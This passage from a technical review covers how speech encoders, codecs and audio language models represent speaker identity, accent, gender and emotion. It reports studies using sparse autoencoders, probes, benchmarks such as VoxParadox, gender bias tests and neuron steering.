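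The separation was incomplete even among the known readers. When Liu's team averaged the vectors for every combination of reader and phoneme, two of the 13 strongest directions in that data separated men from women and also varied with the phoneme. Separate averages for speakers and phonemes can also miss how a particular speaker pronounces a particular phoneme, which is largely what accents consist of. For example, if Anna pronounces "s" in an unusual way, this has little effect on her overall average or on the average "s".

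### Features in speaker embeddings

Researchers choose the labels before computing averages like these, so they only find directions for properties they already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. If one of its features responded only to a speaker's voice, that would be good evidence that the network itself represents the voice separately from the words and the accent.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on about 1.1 million speaker embeddings from customer-service calls. Most features matched nothing the researchers could hear. To find a useful one, they labelled some clips as English or Spanish and picked the feature that best separated the two languages. In an autoencoder with 200 features, this feature activated on 95.5% of the Spanish clips, and 99.2% of the clips that activated it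 were Spanish.

Of the English clips that wrongly activated the Spanish feature, 91% came from people who seemed to be native Spanish speakers, so the feature responds to accent as well as language. (The test scores imply only about three such clips, so the 91% presumably comes from a larger set.) In an autoencoder with 300 features, the Spanish feature split into one for men and one for women, so what counts as a single feature depends on how many features the researcher chooses.

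Steering with the feature also worked, but crudely. The researchers scored each embedding by its similarity to the average Spanish embedding minus its similarity to the average English one. Switching the feature off in Spanish clips lowered their mean score from 0.16 to −0.52, so they scored as far more English than real English clips, which averaged −0.09. The researchers did not report whether the steered embeddings still matched the original caller.

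In *LISE*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool here, because voices vary continuously from dark to bright or smooth to creaky. They instead rebuild each speaker embedding from 35 nearly perpendicular components, each with a weight of zero or more. For embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker network, this raised the equal error rate only from 1.8% to 2.1%.

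Listeners could hear what most of the components stood for. After hearing three speakers with very high weights on a component and three with very low weights, 25 participants sorted new speakers into the right group 83.9% of the time. Accuracy with ordinary principal components was 59.1%. The task was easy, though, because the new speakers also came from the extremes of nearly 6,000 people, and for some components gender alone may have been enough to sort them. Participants described the components with phrases like "slower-paced female" and "male, creaky voice", which mix several traits. Three of the 35 components captured the language being spoken.

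### Features in speech encoders and codecs

Speaker embeddings hold little information about words, so separating identity from words is easier in them. The main study of full speech encoders is AudioSAE, by Aparin and colleagues. When they compared training runs, they counted two features as the same if both were active in more than half of the moments when at least one was.

The finding that over half of the features reappear holds only in the later layers. In HuBERT, 7% reappeared at layer 1, 29% at layer 4, 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. This is a problem for studying speakers, because speaker identity is usually easiest to read in the early layers. Features also differ between encoders. At layer 12, only 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had a match in Whisper, so a monitor built on one encoder's features would need to be rebuilt for the other.

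The 19 to 27% figure for erasing a concept comes from a test on spoken letters. Removing the 1,152 features most strongly tied to the letter "A", or 19% of the total, almost erased it. The other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27% of the features were removed. The evidence of separation is the gap between these two percentages, which is narrow, and the recordings came from only five speakers.

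Accent was spread across even more features. Erasing the differences between five English accents took about 2,000 features, almost a third of the total. For simpler distinctions such as gender, the 10 to 150 most informative features captured most of the information. Aparin's team did not test speaker identification or verification, so AudioSAE does not show whether individual speakers have their own features.

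Audio codecs matter for speech models that talk because the codec's tokens become the model's voice. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for accent in four codecs, including Mimi, which Moshi uses. For each codec, they trained one classifier to tell American from British speakers using the codec's vectors and another using the sparse autoencoder's features. They then compared the two classifiers' scores on speakers neither had been trained on.

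On Mimi's own vectors, the accent classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 89%. It lost 5 to 10 points when the autoencoder could use very few features at once. For one version of the codec EnCodec, the loss was 16 to 20 points, so its accent information does not break down into a few features. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer encoded accent mostly in which features were active, while DAC and, less consistently, EnCodec encoded it more in how strongly they were active. A monitor that only checks whether a feature is active could therefore work for Mimi, the codec Moshi uses, and fail on another codec.

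In a second paper with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed these features and turned the result back into sound. They chose 30 features that were more active for one group of speakers and 30 for another, then suppressed the first set and set the second to a chosen strength. Automatic classifiers judged the output. The results depended on the trait:

- Gender was the easiest to change. Female voices became male to the classifier in all five codecs, and male voices became clearly female in three.
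- Making older speakers sound younger worked in every codec, but the reverse was unreliable. In EnCodec, young speakers never sounded older than they did without steering.
- British and American accents could be pushed in either direction, but moving American speech towards a South Asian accent had only a small effect.

Changing 30 random features in Mimi had less effect, which suggests that the chosen ones carry the traits. They also carry part of the words, since steering generally increased transcription errors and reduced sound quality. Some of this damage may come from unnatural feature values rather than shared features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

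### Forcing a separation

Training an autoencoder only to rebuild its input does not favour separate features for speaker and words. To encourage this separation, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, assigned each of 5,120 features to a linguistic or a paralinguistic group. During training, a phoneme recogniser used the linguistic group, while classifiers for speaker, emotion and prosody used the paralinguistic group.

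They also attached adversaries, which are classifiers trained to detect information that doesn't belong in each group of features. For example, one adversary predicted the speaker from the linguistic features, and the researchers trained the autoencoder to make those predictions fail. Afterwards they trained fresh probes, because an encoder can defeat the adversary it was trained against and still leave information that another classifier can detect.

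The table shows results for WavLM-Large as percentages. "Fixed" means the researchers chose the groups in advance, and "learned" means training assigned the features. The audiobooks have 251 speakers and the podcasts 700, so guessing would identify the speaker in 0.4% and 0.14% of clips, respectively. The emotion score is the share of clips recognised for each emotion, averaged across emotions.

| Features | Phoneme errors, audiobooks | Speaker, audiobooks | Speaker, podcasts | Emotion, podcasts |
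|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 6.8 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| Linguistic, fixed | 10.7 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 48.0 |
| Paralinguistic, fixed | 94.8 | 99.6 | 69.4 | 60.1 |
| Linguistic, learned | 9.4 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 53.6 |
| Paralinguistic, learned | 80.8 | 99.8 | 70.6 | 60.7 |

On audiobooks with fixed groups, the separation is close to complete. On podcasts, which are nearer to real conversation, the linguistic features still identified the speaker in 19 to 29% of clips, more than 100 times the chance rate. Emotion leaked into these features even more. Some of that leak is unavoidable because words such as "furious" reveal an emotion however someone says them.

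Most of the separation came from the adversaries. Without them, the linguistic features of SPEAR, the other encoder in the study, identified the speaker 99.8% of the time. With fixed groups, the adversary against speaker identity cut speaker accuracy from 100% to 6.2% but also raised phoneme errors from 4.6% to 10.0%. If speaker and phonemes were fully separate in the encoder, phoneme errors should have barely changed.

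The best result comes from an experiment that combined one clip's linguistic features with another's paralinguistic features, using 250 pairs of clips from different speakers. A probe identified the second speaker 98% of the time, and the first clip's phonemes survived in more than 99% of cases. This shows that the two groups of features can be recombined, although the probes were run on rebuilt encoder vectors that nobody turned into sound.

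Guta's team also tested *Eta-WavLM* (2025), a much simpler method that predicts WavLM's vectors from a speaker embedding with a linear equation and subtracts the prediction. The original paper reports a large drop in speaker accuracy and shows a two-dimensional plot with no visible speaker clusters. In the new test, accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 95.4% on audiobooks and from 74.9% to 66.2% on podcasts. Different probes or layers may explain the disagreement. A two-dimensional plot can also fail to show clusters that a probe can still detect in the full vector.

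The routed autoencoder has not been tested on accents. Its phoneme labels came mainly from a pronouncing dictionary, so recording that someone says "bath" with a long vowel does not improve the linguistic features. But that detail helps identify the speaker, so accent would probably end up among the paralinguistic features, with timbre.

### Why accent is harder

If networks give separate directions to things that vary independently, accent should be especially hard to separate from speaker identity. As Yang and Hansen (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, a speaker nearly always has the same accent. Knowing who is speaking is therefore usually enough to predict the accent, though it barely helps predict the next phoneme.

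With the averaging method, separation is impossible by construction. When each speaker has one accent, an accent's average vector is just an average of its speakers' averages:

μ(Scottish) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Any direction between accent averages therefore lies inside the space of speaker directions. Suppose two Scottish speakers have the averages (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two Irish speakers have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number separates the accents, but it also helps tell the four speakers apart. Removing it leaves each Scottish speaker with the same average as one of the Irish speakers.

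Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so removing the accent may do less harm. Using 28 speakers, Yang and Hansen removed the directions between the average embeddings of seven accents. The equal error rate of ECAPA embeddings fell from 0.75% to 0.48%, so accent was not needed to recognise these speakers. For embeddings from a WavLM-based network, the error rate rose from 9.7% to 16.6%. After the removal, an accent classifier scored about zero on both, which is worse than guessing among seven accents. That score may be an artefact of the small sample and is poor evidence that the accent had gone.

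Networks trained to recognise accents have the opposite problem, because they learn to recognise people. In *Multi-Scale Accent Modeling and Disentangling for Multi-Speaker Multi-Accent Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024), accent embeddings formed a separate cluster for each speaker within an accent unless the training discouraged it. Adversarial training may not reliably separate the two. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, used it to try to remove gender, age and accent information together. As they strengthened the adversarial training, the equal error rate for recognising speakers rose from 24% to 40%, while a nonlinear probe's accuracy on accent stayed at 41%. About half of the speakers were American, so always answering "American" would probably have scored higher than the probe. The probe's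 result is therefore weak evidence of how much accent information remained.

Changing the data works better. *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) used voice conversion, which replaces the timbre of a recording but keeps the pronunciation. Each accent then occurs in many voices, so the classifier can no longer infer the accent by recognising the speaker. Its accuracy across 13 accents, tested on speakers absent from training, rose from 56% to 66%.

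The team got the same 66% without conversion by using embeddings designed to leave out timbre. Adding converted speech to those embeddings brought no further gain, which suggests that both methods fix the same problem. Accent and timbre can therefore be separated to a useful degree if the embedding is designed for it or the training data breaks the link between them, which ordinary recordings don't do because each person speaks with only one accent.

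## Does speaker identity reach the language model, and does the model use it?

An audio language model can lose a speaker's identity after the encoder has preserved it, or keep it without using it. The difference affects how to monitor an assistant to stop it from copying its caller's voice. A monitor has to read the caller's identity from the layers before it fades, and could raise false alarms if the identity survives but has no effect on the output.

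### Speaker identity inside Gemma-4-12B

Gemma-4-12B has no speech encoder, so any loss of speaker identity happens inside the language model, where Rahul and colleagues could follow it layer by layer. They averaged the vectors over each utterance for speaker and gender, and used single 40-millisecond slices for pitch and speech sounds.

| Property | Measure | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
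| Pitch | R² | 0.93 (layer 4) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker | Accuracy | 99.7% (layer 6) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender | F1 | 0.998 (layer 8) | 0.95 or more | 0.998 |
| Speech sound | F1 | 0.65 (layer 11) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The speaker probe was nearly perfect from about layer 3 to layer 8 but had lost almost all its accuracy by layer 24. At the last layer it scored 0.4%, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. A probe that could tell men from women and then guessed among speakers of the right gender would also score 0.4%, so gender may be the only speaker information left at that layer.

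The paper gives the same gender score for layers 8 and 48, but it lists only layers 1 to 33 as staying within 5% of the peak. Either the score dips between layers 33 and 48 or one of the numbers is wrong. Either way, gender clearly lasts through many more layers than identity does.

Information about speech sounds declines almost as sharply as information about the speaker. The model presumably has little use for the sounds once it has identified the words, so speaker identity may be lost as part of a general loss of acoustic information rather than removed specifically.

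The fading also leaves open whether Gemma can use the speaker's identity. Rahul's team ran the base model on recordings with no question attached and probed only the audio positions. In a Transformer, the words of a question that follows the recording can take in information from the audio positions at every layer, so they could copy the speaker's identity around layer 6, before it fades from those positions. Nobody tested this, and the team did not change any vectors to see whether the output changed.

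There is some evidence that information about the speaker reaches the middle layers of another model, Qwen3-Omni. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied the logit lens to the model's audio positions and found words in those layers for the speaker's role or emotion that were missing from the model's own emotion-free caption of the same clip. These words are general descriptions, though, and don't identify a particular person. The model also answered more questions correctly from the audio than from the caption.

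### From transcripts to comparing voices

*Just ASR + LLM?* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found that two audio language models, Qwen-Audio and WavLLM, answered questions about conversations much as if they had only a transcript. The models were tested on dialogues between a man and a woman from the English listening test in China's college entrance exam. If the woman wants beef and the man wants fish, the question "What does the woman like to eat?" requires telling the two voices apart. Other questions mention the woman, but the dialogue contains only one plausible answer.

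WavLLM scored 73% on questions that could be answered from the words alone and 58% on questions that depended on who was speaking. Qwen-Audio scored 62% and 43%. Llama 3, a text model given a transcript without speaker labels, beat both speech models on the speaker-dependent questions, scoring 64%. When the transcript included each speaker's gender, its score rose to 92%.

The team also built 1,000 simple dialogues in which a man and a woman each name a favourite food, drink or city. When the options included both favourites, every model performed at chance. In another version, the correct answer was "none of the above", but the options included the other person's favourite. WavLLM chose that favourite almost every time.

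Both models are now old, and telling a man from a woman is no longer difficult. Speaker verification, judging whether two clips come from the same person, is harder. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined pairs of clips with a second of silence and asked models how many speakers there were. Guessing would score 50%. Kimi-Audio scored 74% on clips longer than six seconds, but only 53% when the test focused on different recording devices.

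Two later studies used VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrity interviews. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, asked each model to describe both speakers and give a confidence from 0 to 100 that they were the same person. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers:

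s = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The table shows equal error rates in per cent, where 50 is chance. The last column compares only speakers of the same gender.

| System | Standard pairs | Hard pairs | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6 | 38.9 | Thebaud and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1 | 44.3 | Thebaud and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.4 | 46.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 32.0 | 44.7 | Li and colleagues |
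| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained on pairs | 7.0 | 19.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained in two stages | 4.4 | 9.4 | Li and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker network | 0.9 | 1.0 | Thebaud and colleagues |

A model that could detect only gender would do about as well as the two untrained Qwen models. Suppose half of the different-speaker pairs consist of a man and a woman. The model rejects all of those and accepts two thirds of the remaining pairs at random. It then wrongly rejects a third of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts a third of the different-speaker pairs (two thirds of the remaining half), so its equal error rate is 33%. On the hard pairs its equal error rate would be 50%, and the Qwen models do only slightly better.

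GPT-4o does better than gender alone would allow, so it must use something else, perhaps accent. Gemini 3 Flash does worse, even though it stated the speakers' gender correctly 92% of the time. It also does worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a 36% error rate on the standard pairs. The scoring method may partly explain the poor results, because no model used more than 16 different confidence values.

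Li's team cut Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate from 32.0% to 4.37% by training small adapters (sets of added weights) and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the first stage, they trained adapters in the speech encoder to recognise 5,994 speakers. In the second, they froze the encoder and trained adapters in the language model to answer "Yes" or "No" for 200,000 pairs of clips. When they skipped the first stage and trained both sets of adapters together on the pairs, the error rate was 7.01%. The two-stage version had more training overall, so the speaker recognition step may not account for all of the difference.

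The benefit of the first stage disappeared on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese recordings, where the two versions had error rates of 16.7% and 16.5%. Both versions also changed the encoder, so we can't tell from this experiment how much speaker information was already reaching the language model. It does show that a model with the same basic design can compare voices fairly well after relatively little training.

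### Feeding a voice to a text model

Designers can also bypass the speech encoder and give the language model a ready-made speaker embedding as a soft token. A text model normally looks up each text token's vector in a table. A soft token is a vector in the same sequence that comes from another network, so it doesn't have to correspond to any word.

Thebaud and colleagues used a single linear layer to convert embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN into soft tokens for TinyLlama, a text model with 1.1 billion parameters. The error rate on the standard pairs was 1.9% with adapters in the language model and 5.5% with the language model frozen. Even 5.5% is much lower than the error rate of any of the untrained audio language models.

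Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026), in *Voices as Handles*, gave a frozen text model, Qwen3.5-9B, a harder job. Several people share one assistant and talk to it in separate sessions, and the assistant has to remember who said what. A speaker network turns each utterance into an embedding e of 256 numbers, and a small trained network P turns that into four soft tokens:

(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = P(e)

Each h has 4,096 numbers, as many as the vector for an ordinary token. The researchers call these four tokens a speaker handle and put them before the transcript of the utterance, where a written transcript would have the speaker's name.

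The researchers trained P in three stages. The first used tasks such as copying what a given speaker had said, the second reworded those tasks, and the third covered grouping turns by speaker, counting speakers and putting events in order. The researchers paired each voice with unrelated sentences so that the words could not reveal the speaker.

SpeakerBind is a benchmark built to test the handles. In one task, several users mention different hobbies over several sessions, and then one of them asks which hobbies they had practised. The model has to collect only that person's hobbies. Accuracy across the benchmark was 70.4% with handles, 71.9% with correct written speaker labels and 24.2% with the transcript alone.

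Giving the relevant turns the wrong people's handles lowered accuracy to 3.0%, and giving everyone the same handle lowered it to 27.8%, so the model does use the handles.

Speaker information can also be readable without being very useful. When P was trained on all the tasks at once instead of in stages, it still verified speakers on the hard pairs with 91% accuracy, but its accuracy at collecting one person's facts dropped from 52.6% to 7.0%.

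The handles therefore show that an ordinary text model can reason about who is speaking if it gets this information in a suitable form, but not whether the encoders in ordinary audio language models provide it that way. A simpler system that grouped the embeddings by speaker and wrote labels into the transcript did nearly as well, at 69.95%.

### When the words contradict the voice

In most recordings, the words and the voice agree, so a model may get the right answer from either. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) built a benchmark, VoxParadox, to separate the two sources. It has 2,000 synthetic clips, 200 for each of ten tasks, and in every clip the words make a false claim about the sound. For example, a speaker with an elderly voice might claim to be a child, or several people might say that only one person is speaking.

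GPT-4o wrote the scripts and speech synthesisers read them aloud. The researchers controlled the true answer by choosing voices of known age and gender, joining clips from known speakers, or changing the pitch, speed or volume. They kept a clip only if Whisper transcribed every word correctly. The model then answered a multiple-choice question about the sound, and the options included the true answer and the false claim.

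Twelve models averaged 15.33% accuracy and chose the false claim 64.34% of the time. The best, Audio Flamingo 2, was right 30.85% of the time. GPT-4o Audio scored 8.6% and Qwen3-Omni 10.6%, and both chose the false claim more than 80% of the time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the words usually misled the models. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

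Playing the clips backwards makes the words unintelligible but keeps much of the voice. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 43.9% on the reversed clips, and Audio Flamingo 3's rose from 17.4% to 38.8%. Evidently, these models can use the sound when they can't understand the words.

Following the words can be reasonable, though, as when someone with a low voice says she is a woman. A developer may have trained the model to believe her. But that doesn't justify the models' poor results on pitch and speaking speed.

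The speaker identity task is less informative than the others. It strings several clips together, and in each one the speaker gives a number, such as "I am the 2nd speaker." The model has to pick the clip with the same speaker as the first, while the numbers point to the wrong one. The best model scored 30%, but people chose the right clip only 67% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right on only half of the examples they judged. Some of the synthetic voices may have been too similar to tell apart.

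Pang and colleagues then probed Audio Flamingo 3 at every second layer, from the start of its encoder to the end of its language model. For pitch, volume and speed, the probes often did better in the middle of the encoder than at its last layer, whose output normally feeds the language model. On several tasks, probe accuracy also dropped at the boundary between the encoder and the language model. For speaker identity, probe accuracy instead rose in the deeper layers of the language model, but the model's own answers were right only 23.5% of the time.

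This rise doesn't contradict the fall in Gemma-4-12B, because the probes tested different things. Gemma's probe tested whether one person could be identified among several hundred. The VoxParadox probe tested whether matching clips in a recording could be found, and a language model could make that comparison in its later layers without keeping a detailed record of each voice.

The probes on VoxParadox may also have used the words in the clips. The gender scripts always claim the opposite of the true gender, and the emotion scripts always swap happy with sad or angry with neutral, so a probe could learn to reverse the claim without detecting anything in the voice. To check that their results did not depend on the artificial clips, the researchers repeated the probing on real celebrity interviews. For many tasks, the probes were still much more accurate than the model's answers. The model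 therefore probably leaves some of the information unused, as it also tends to do with emotional tone.

Their repair deals with the lost information and the unused information separately. It takes vectors H from four middle layers of the encoder as well as the last one, adapts each with its own small network P and adds them up:

Z = α₁P₁(H₁) + α₂P₂(H₂) + … + α₅P₅(H₅)

The weights α depend on the question, so the mixture can draw on different layers for a question about pitch than for one about emotion. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model to use the mixture, and afterward trained it to prefer the right answer in pairs of right and wrong answers. They used no VoxParadox clips in training.

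Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 17.4% to 65.2% and followed the false claim in 22.6% of cases, down from 68.5%. Qwen2-Audio improved from 14.9% to 72.3%. Audio Flamingo 3 reached only 34.8% when fine-tuned without the extra layers, so access to the middle of the encoder made a large difference. The model's performance on a general test of speech understanding hardly changed.

Speaker identity improved much less, from 23.5% to 37.0% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 24.5% to 30.0% in Qwen2-Audio. The ambiguous clips may be part of the reason. Comparing people across a conversation is also a different problem from judging whether one clip is higher than another, and Li's results suggest that it needs its own training.

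### When a voice changes the answer

Models often don't use the speaker's voice, but it can still influence their output. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio language models on 1,370 clips, pairing each clip of a man with one of a woman of similar age and accent saying the same words. The models chose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional".

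Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias, with a log odds ratio of 0.63 for professions, so the odds of it choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. The effect was smaller when the researchers gave it the same words as text with a typically male or female name in front. The log odds ratio was then 0.23, which makes the odds about 1.3 times as high for a male name.

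The models that were better at detecting the speaker's gender also tended to be more biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified gender correctly 99% of the time, whereas Llama-Omni and Voxtral were near or below chance and showed no significant bias. Changing the pitch of the recordings while keeping the words the same also altered the strength of the stereotypes, so pitch itself must affect the answers.

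However, the question asked for a description of the speaker, so the models had a reason to consider the voice. In *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) instead used questions that people might ask an assistant. They recorded each of 1,151 questions in four male and four female synthetic voices and played the 9,208 clips to six models from the LLaMA-Omni family.

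The models' answers to male and female voices overlapped by 0.83 to 0.97, where 1 means they chose each option equally often for both. The overlap was high even for questions whose correct answer depends on sex, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?" On another set of questions, five of the six models preferred stereotypically male options. Making the voices gender-neutral barely changed that preference, so the speaker's gender can't have been the main cause.

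Choi's team attributes this male preference to the Whisper encoder, because the text models inside LLaMA-Omni did not show it. The extra training that connects the encoder to the text model could also have produced it. The weak effect of the voice is consistent with Holtermann's finding that LLaMA-Omni couldn't reliably detect gender. How much a model uses the voice apparently varies a good deal between models.

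Neither study shows that answers depend on which person is speaking. Many speakers share a gender or pitch, and these two traits also persisted longest in Gemma-4-12B.

### Refusing to identify a speaker

A model may also fail to name a speaker because its developer trained it not to. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by voice, mainly to protect privacy. The model is still allowed to identify a quotation from its words, so if an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source. It should refuse to name a celebrity who is saying something ordinary.

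According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), an early version refused 83% of the requests it should refuse and complied with 70% of those it should answer. The released version refused 98% and complied with 83%. These figures measure whether the model follows the policy, not whether it can recognise voices, because a model with no speaker information could also score 100% on refusals.

Other tests suggest that GPT-4o has more information about speakers than it always reveals. When Holtermann and colleagues asked GPT-4o Audio for a speaker's gender, it consistently declined. When Thebaud and colleagues asked it to describe two speakers and judge whether they were the same person, it stated a gender in 99% of its responses and was right 97% of the time. It also gave a usable same-or-different answer for nearly every pair. In VoxParadox, where the spoken words claimed the opposite gender,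 it chose the correct gender in only 1% of cases. The tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the wording of the task clearly matters.

Refusals can also make a newer model look less capable than an older one. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), GPT-4o's estimates of children's ages were 1.0 year lower on average, and closer to the correct range, when it heard their voices instead of reading their words. The drop was 2.2 years for Gemini and 7.0 for Nemotron. GPT-4o's successor, gpt-audio, refused every question about whether a child in one dataset was over 13, so its answers don't show whether it can detect a child's voice. A probe might, but outside researchers can't run one without access to the model's internal vectors.

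## How do audio language models represent emotion, and why do they often ignore it?

Emotion is easier to find than identity inside an audio language model, partly because the model's vocabulary has words for emotions. In several models, researchers have found neurons that the model needs to name a speaker's emotion. Yet the same models often rely only on the words, for example when someone says "I'm fine" while crying.

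### Neurons for recognising emotion

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They played each model recordings from three collections of emotional speech and asked it to pick the speaker's emotion from a numbered list. They changed the numbering with every clip so that a bias toward one number could not be mistaken for a bias toward one emotion. For the next step, they kept only the clips the model had labelled correctly.

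The researchers then recorded the neurons in the feed-forward block of each language-model layer, the part that processes one position at a time. Each neuron has a gate, a number that scales what the neuron passes on. They counted a neuron as active wherever its gate was above zero. For neuron n and emotion e, they computed

P(n, e) = (active positions in clips of emotion e) / (all positions in clips of emotion e)

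The researchers tried four ways of choosing neurons based on how often each one was active for each emotion. One of the two that worked well scores a neuron by the gap between its highest frequency and its second highest. For example, a neuron that is active at 60% of positions in angry clips, 35% in sad clips and 30% in happy clips scores 25 points for anger and zero for the other two. The researchers labelled the 0.5% of neurons with the highest anger scores as anger neurons, and chose neurons for the other emotions in the same way.

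Finally, the researchers altered these neurons while the model processed new clips. They switched a neuron off by multiplying its gate by zero, or amplified it by multiplying the gate by 1 + α. The table shows the average accuracy before any alteration, in per cent, and how much accuracy then changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Switched off: target emotion | Switched off: other emotions | Amplified: target emotion | Amplified: other emotions |
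|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 46.2 | −13.5 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 56.6 | −11.7 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 53.6 | −14.6 | +0.7 | +3.4 | −0.7 |

Switching off the anger neurons makes a model worse at recognising anger but hardly affects its recognition of other emotions. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most about half a point. The result depends heavily on how the neurons are selected. When the researchers switched off the most active neurons for each emotion in Audio Flamingo 3, accuracy fell by about 35 points on the target emotion and on all the others, so those neurons must do something more general.

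Amplifying the neurons had a much smaller effect, and it isn't a practical way to improve recognition because someone has to know the emotion before choosing which ones to amplify. The researchers also tried methods that don't need this knowledge, such as amplifying all the emotion neurons at once. The average gain was about one point at best, and Kimi-Audio got slightly worse.

These experiments show that the neurons affect the answer, but not that they respond to tone of voice. People tend to say angry things in an angry voice, so a model can often get the emotion from the words. The LISTEN benchmark (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*) uses the same three collections for the part in which words and tone agree. On that part, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 36.4% from the transcript alone and 36.6% from the recording alone. An anger neuron may therefore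 respond largely to angry words.

Researchers can find emotion neurons using photographs of faces instead of speech. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) selected one set of neurons using speech and another using faces in Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni. The two sets shared few neurons, but they overlapped more for the same emotion than for different emotions.

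Switching off the speech neurons for an emotion lowered recognition of that emotion in speech by 5 to 15 points, and switching off the face neurons for it lowered recognition by 4 to 9 points. Switching off speech neurons also lowered recognition of emotion in faces. Depending on the model and the task, switching off neurons selected from the other medium caused a drop half to four fifths as large as switching off those selected from the same medium.

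The shared neurons probably represent the category "sadness" rather than any feature of a voice, because a sad face and a sad sentence have no sound in common. Researchers using written text have also found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's language model Claude. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the late layers may also encode the choice of an answer. MiniCPM-o's results deserve less weight than the others because it initially recognised only 27% of the emotions in speech, compared with 20% for guessing.

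### Expressing an emotion

Recognising a user's anger and sounding angry are different abilities, and a good assistant often needs only the first. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, scores them separately because a system can understand the user correctly and still answer in an unsuitable voice.

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons involved in expressing emotion. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Kimi-Audio to repeat neutral sentences in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. They kept an attempt only if an emotion recogniser detected the requested emotion and no more than 15% of the words were wrong. They then selected neurons with the same rule as before, using up to 50 successful attempts per emotion.

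Even unmodified, the models were poor at this task. Qwen2.5-Omni sounded sad in 52% of attempts, happy in 45%, surprised in 3% and angry in 0.1%, as measured by the recogniser. Doubling the gates of the neurons for the relevant emotion raised its average success rate by 4.3 points, while doubling those for a different emotion raised it by 0.3. Twenty listeners compared pairs of clips and preferred the steered version 62% of the time and the original 27%.

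Steering also changed the words. Doubling the gates raised Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate from 19% to 30%. Tripling them gained 8.9 points in emotion but raised the word error rate to 204%, or about two errors for every word in the original sentence. The researchers measured these errors in the text the model writes alongside its speech, so the errors reflect changes in what the model was going to say, not just slurred pronunciation.

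The other two models responded less clearly. MiniCPM-o hardly changed. Kimi-Audio gained 1.2 points according to the emotion recogniser but 7.7 according to a second judge, Qwen3-Omni. With new speakers, the effect on anger in Qwen2.5-Omni persisted, but the effect on happiness almost disappeared.

All of these neurons were in the language model. When the researchers repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module, steering had almost no effect, which suggests that the language model determines much of the emotional delivery before synthesis begins. But other researchers have steered emotion in dedicated speech synthesisers, so the result may not apply to every design.

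Nobody has directly tested whether the same neurons are involved in both recognizing and expressing emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the recognition neurons cluster in the first layer, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22, while the expression neurons cluster in layers 11 to 15, which suggests that the two sets differ. In Kimi-Audio, however, both types are common in layers 19 to 22.

Comparing the two published sets neuron by neuron would not settle the question either, because two sets selected for the same task can differ a lot. When Zhao and colleagues selected expression neurons from attempts that people had judged successful, only about a fifth matched the set based on the automatic recogniser. The expression prompt also names the target emotion in writing, so some of the neurons may respond to the word "sad" in the instruction.

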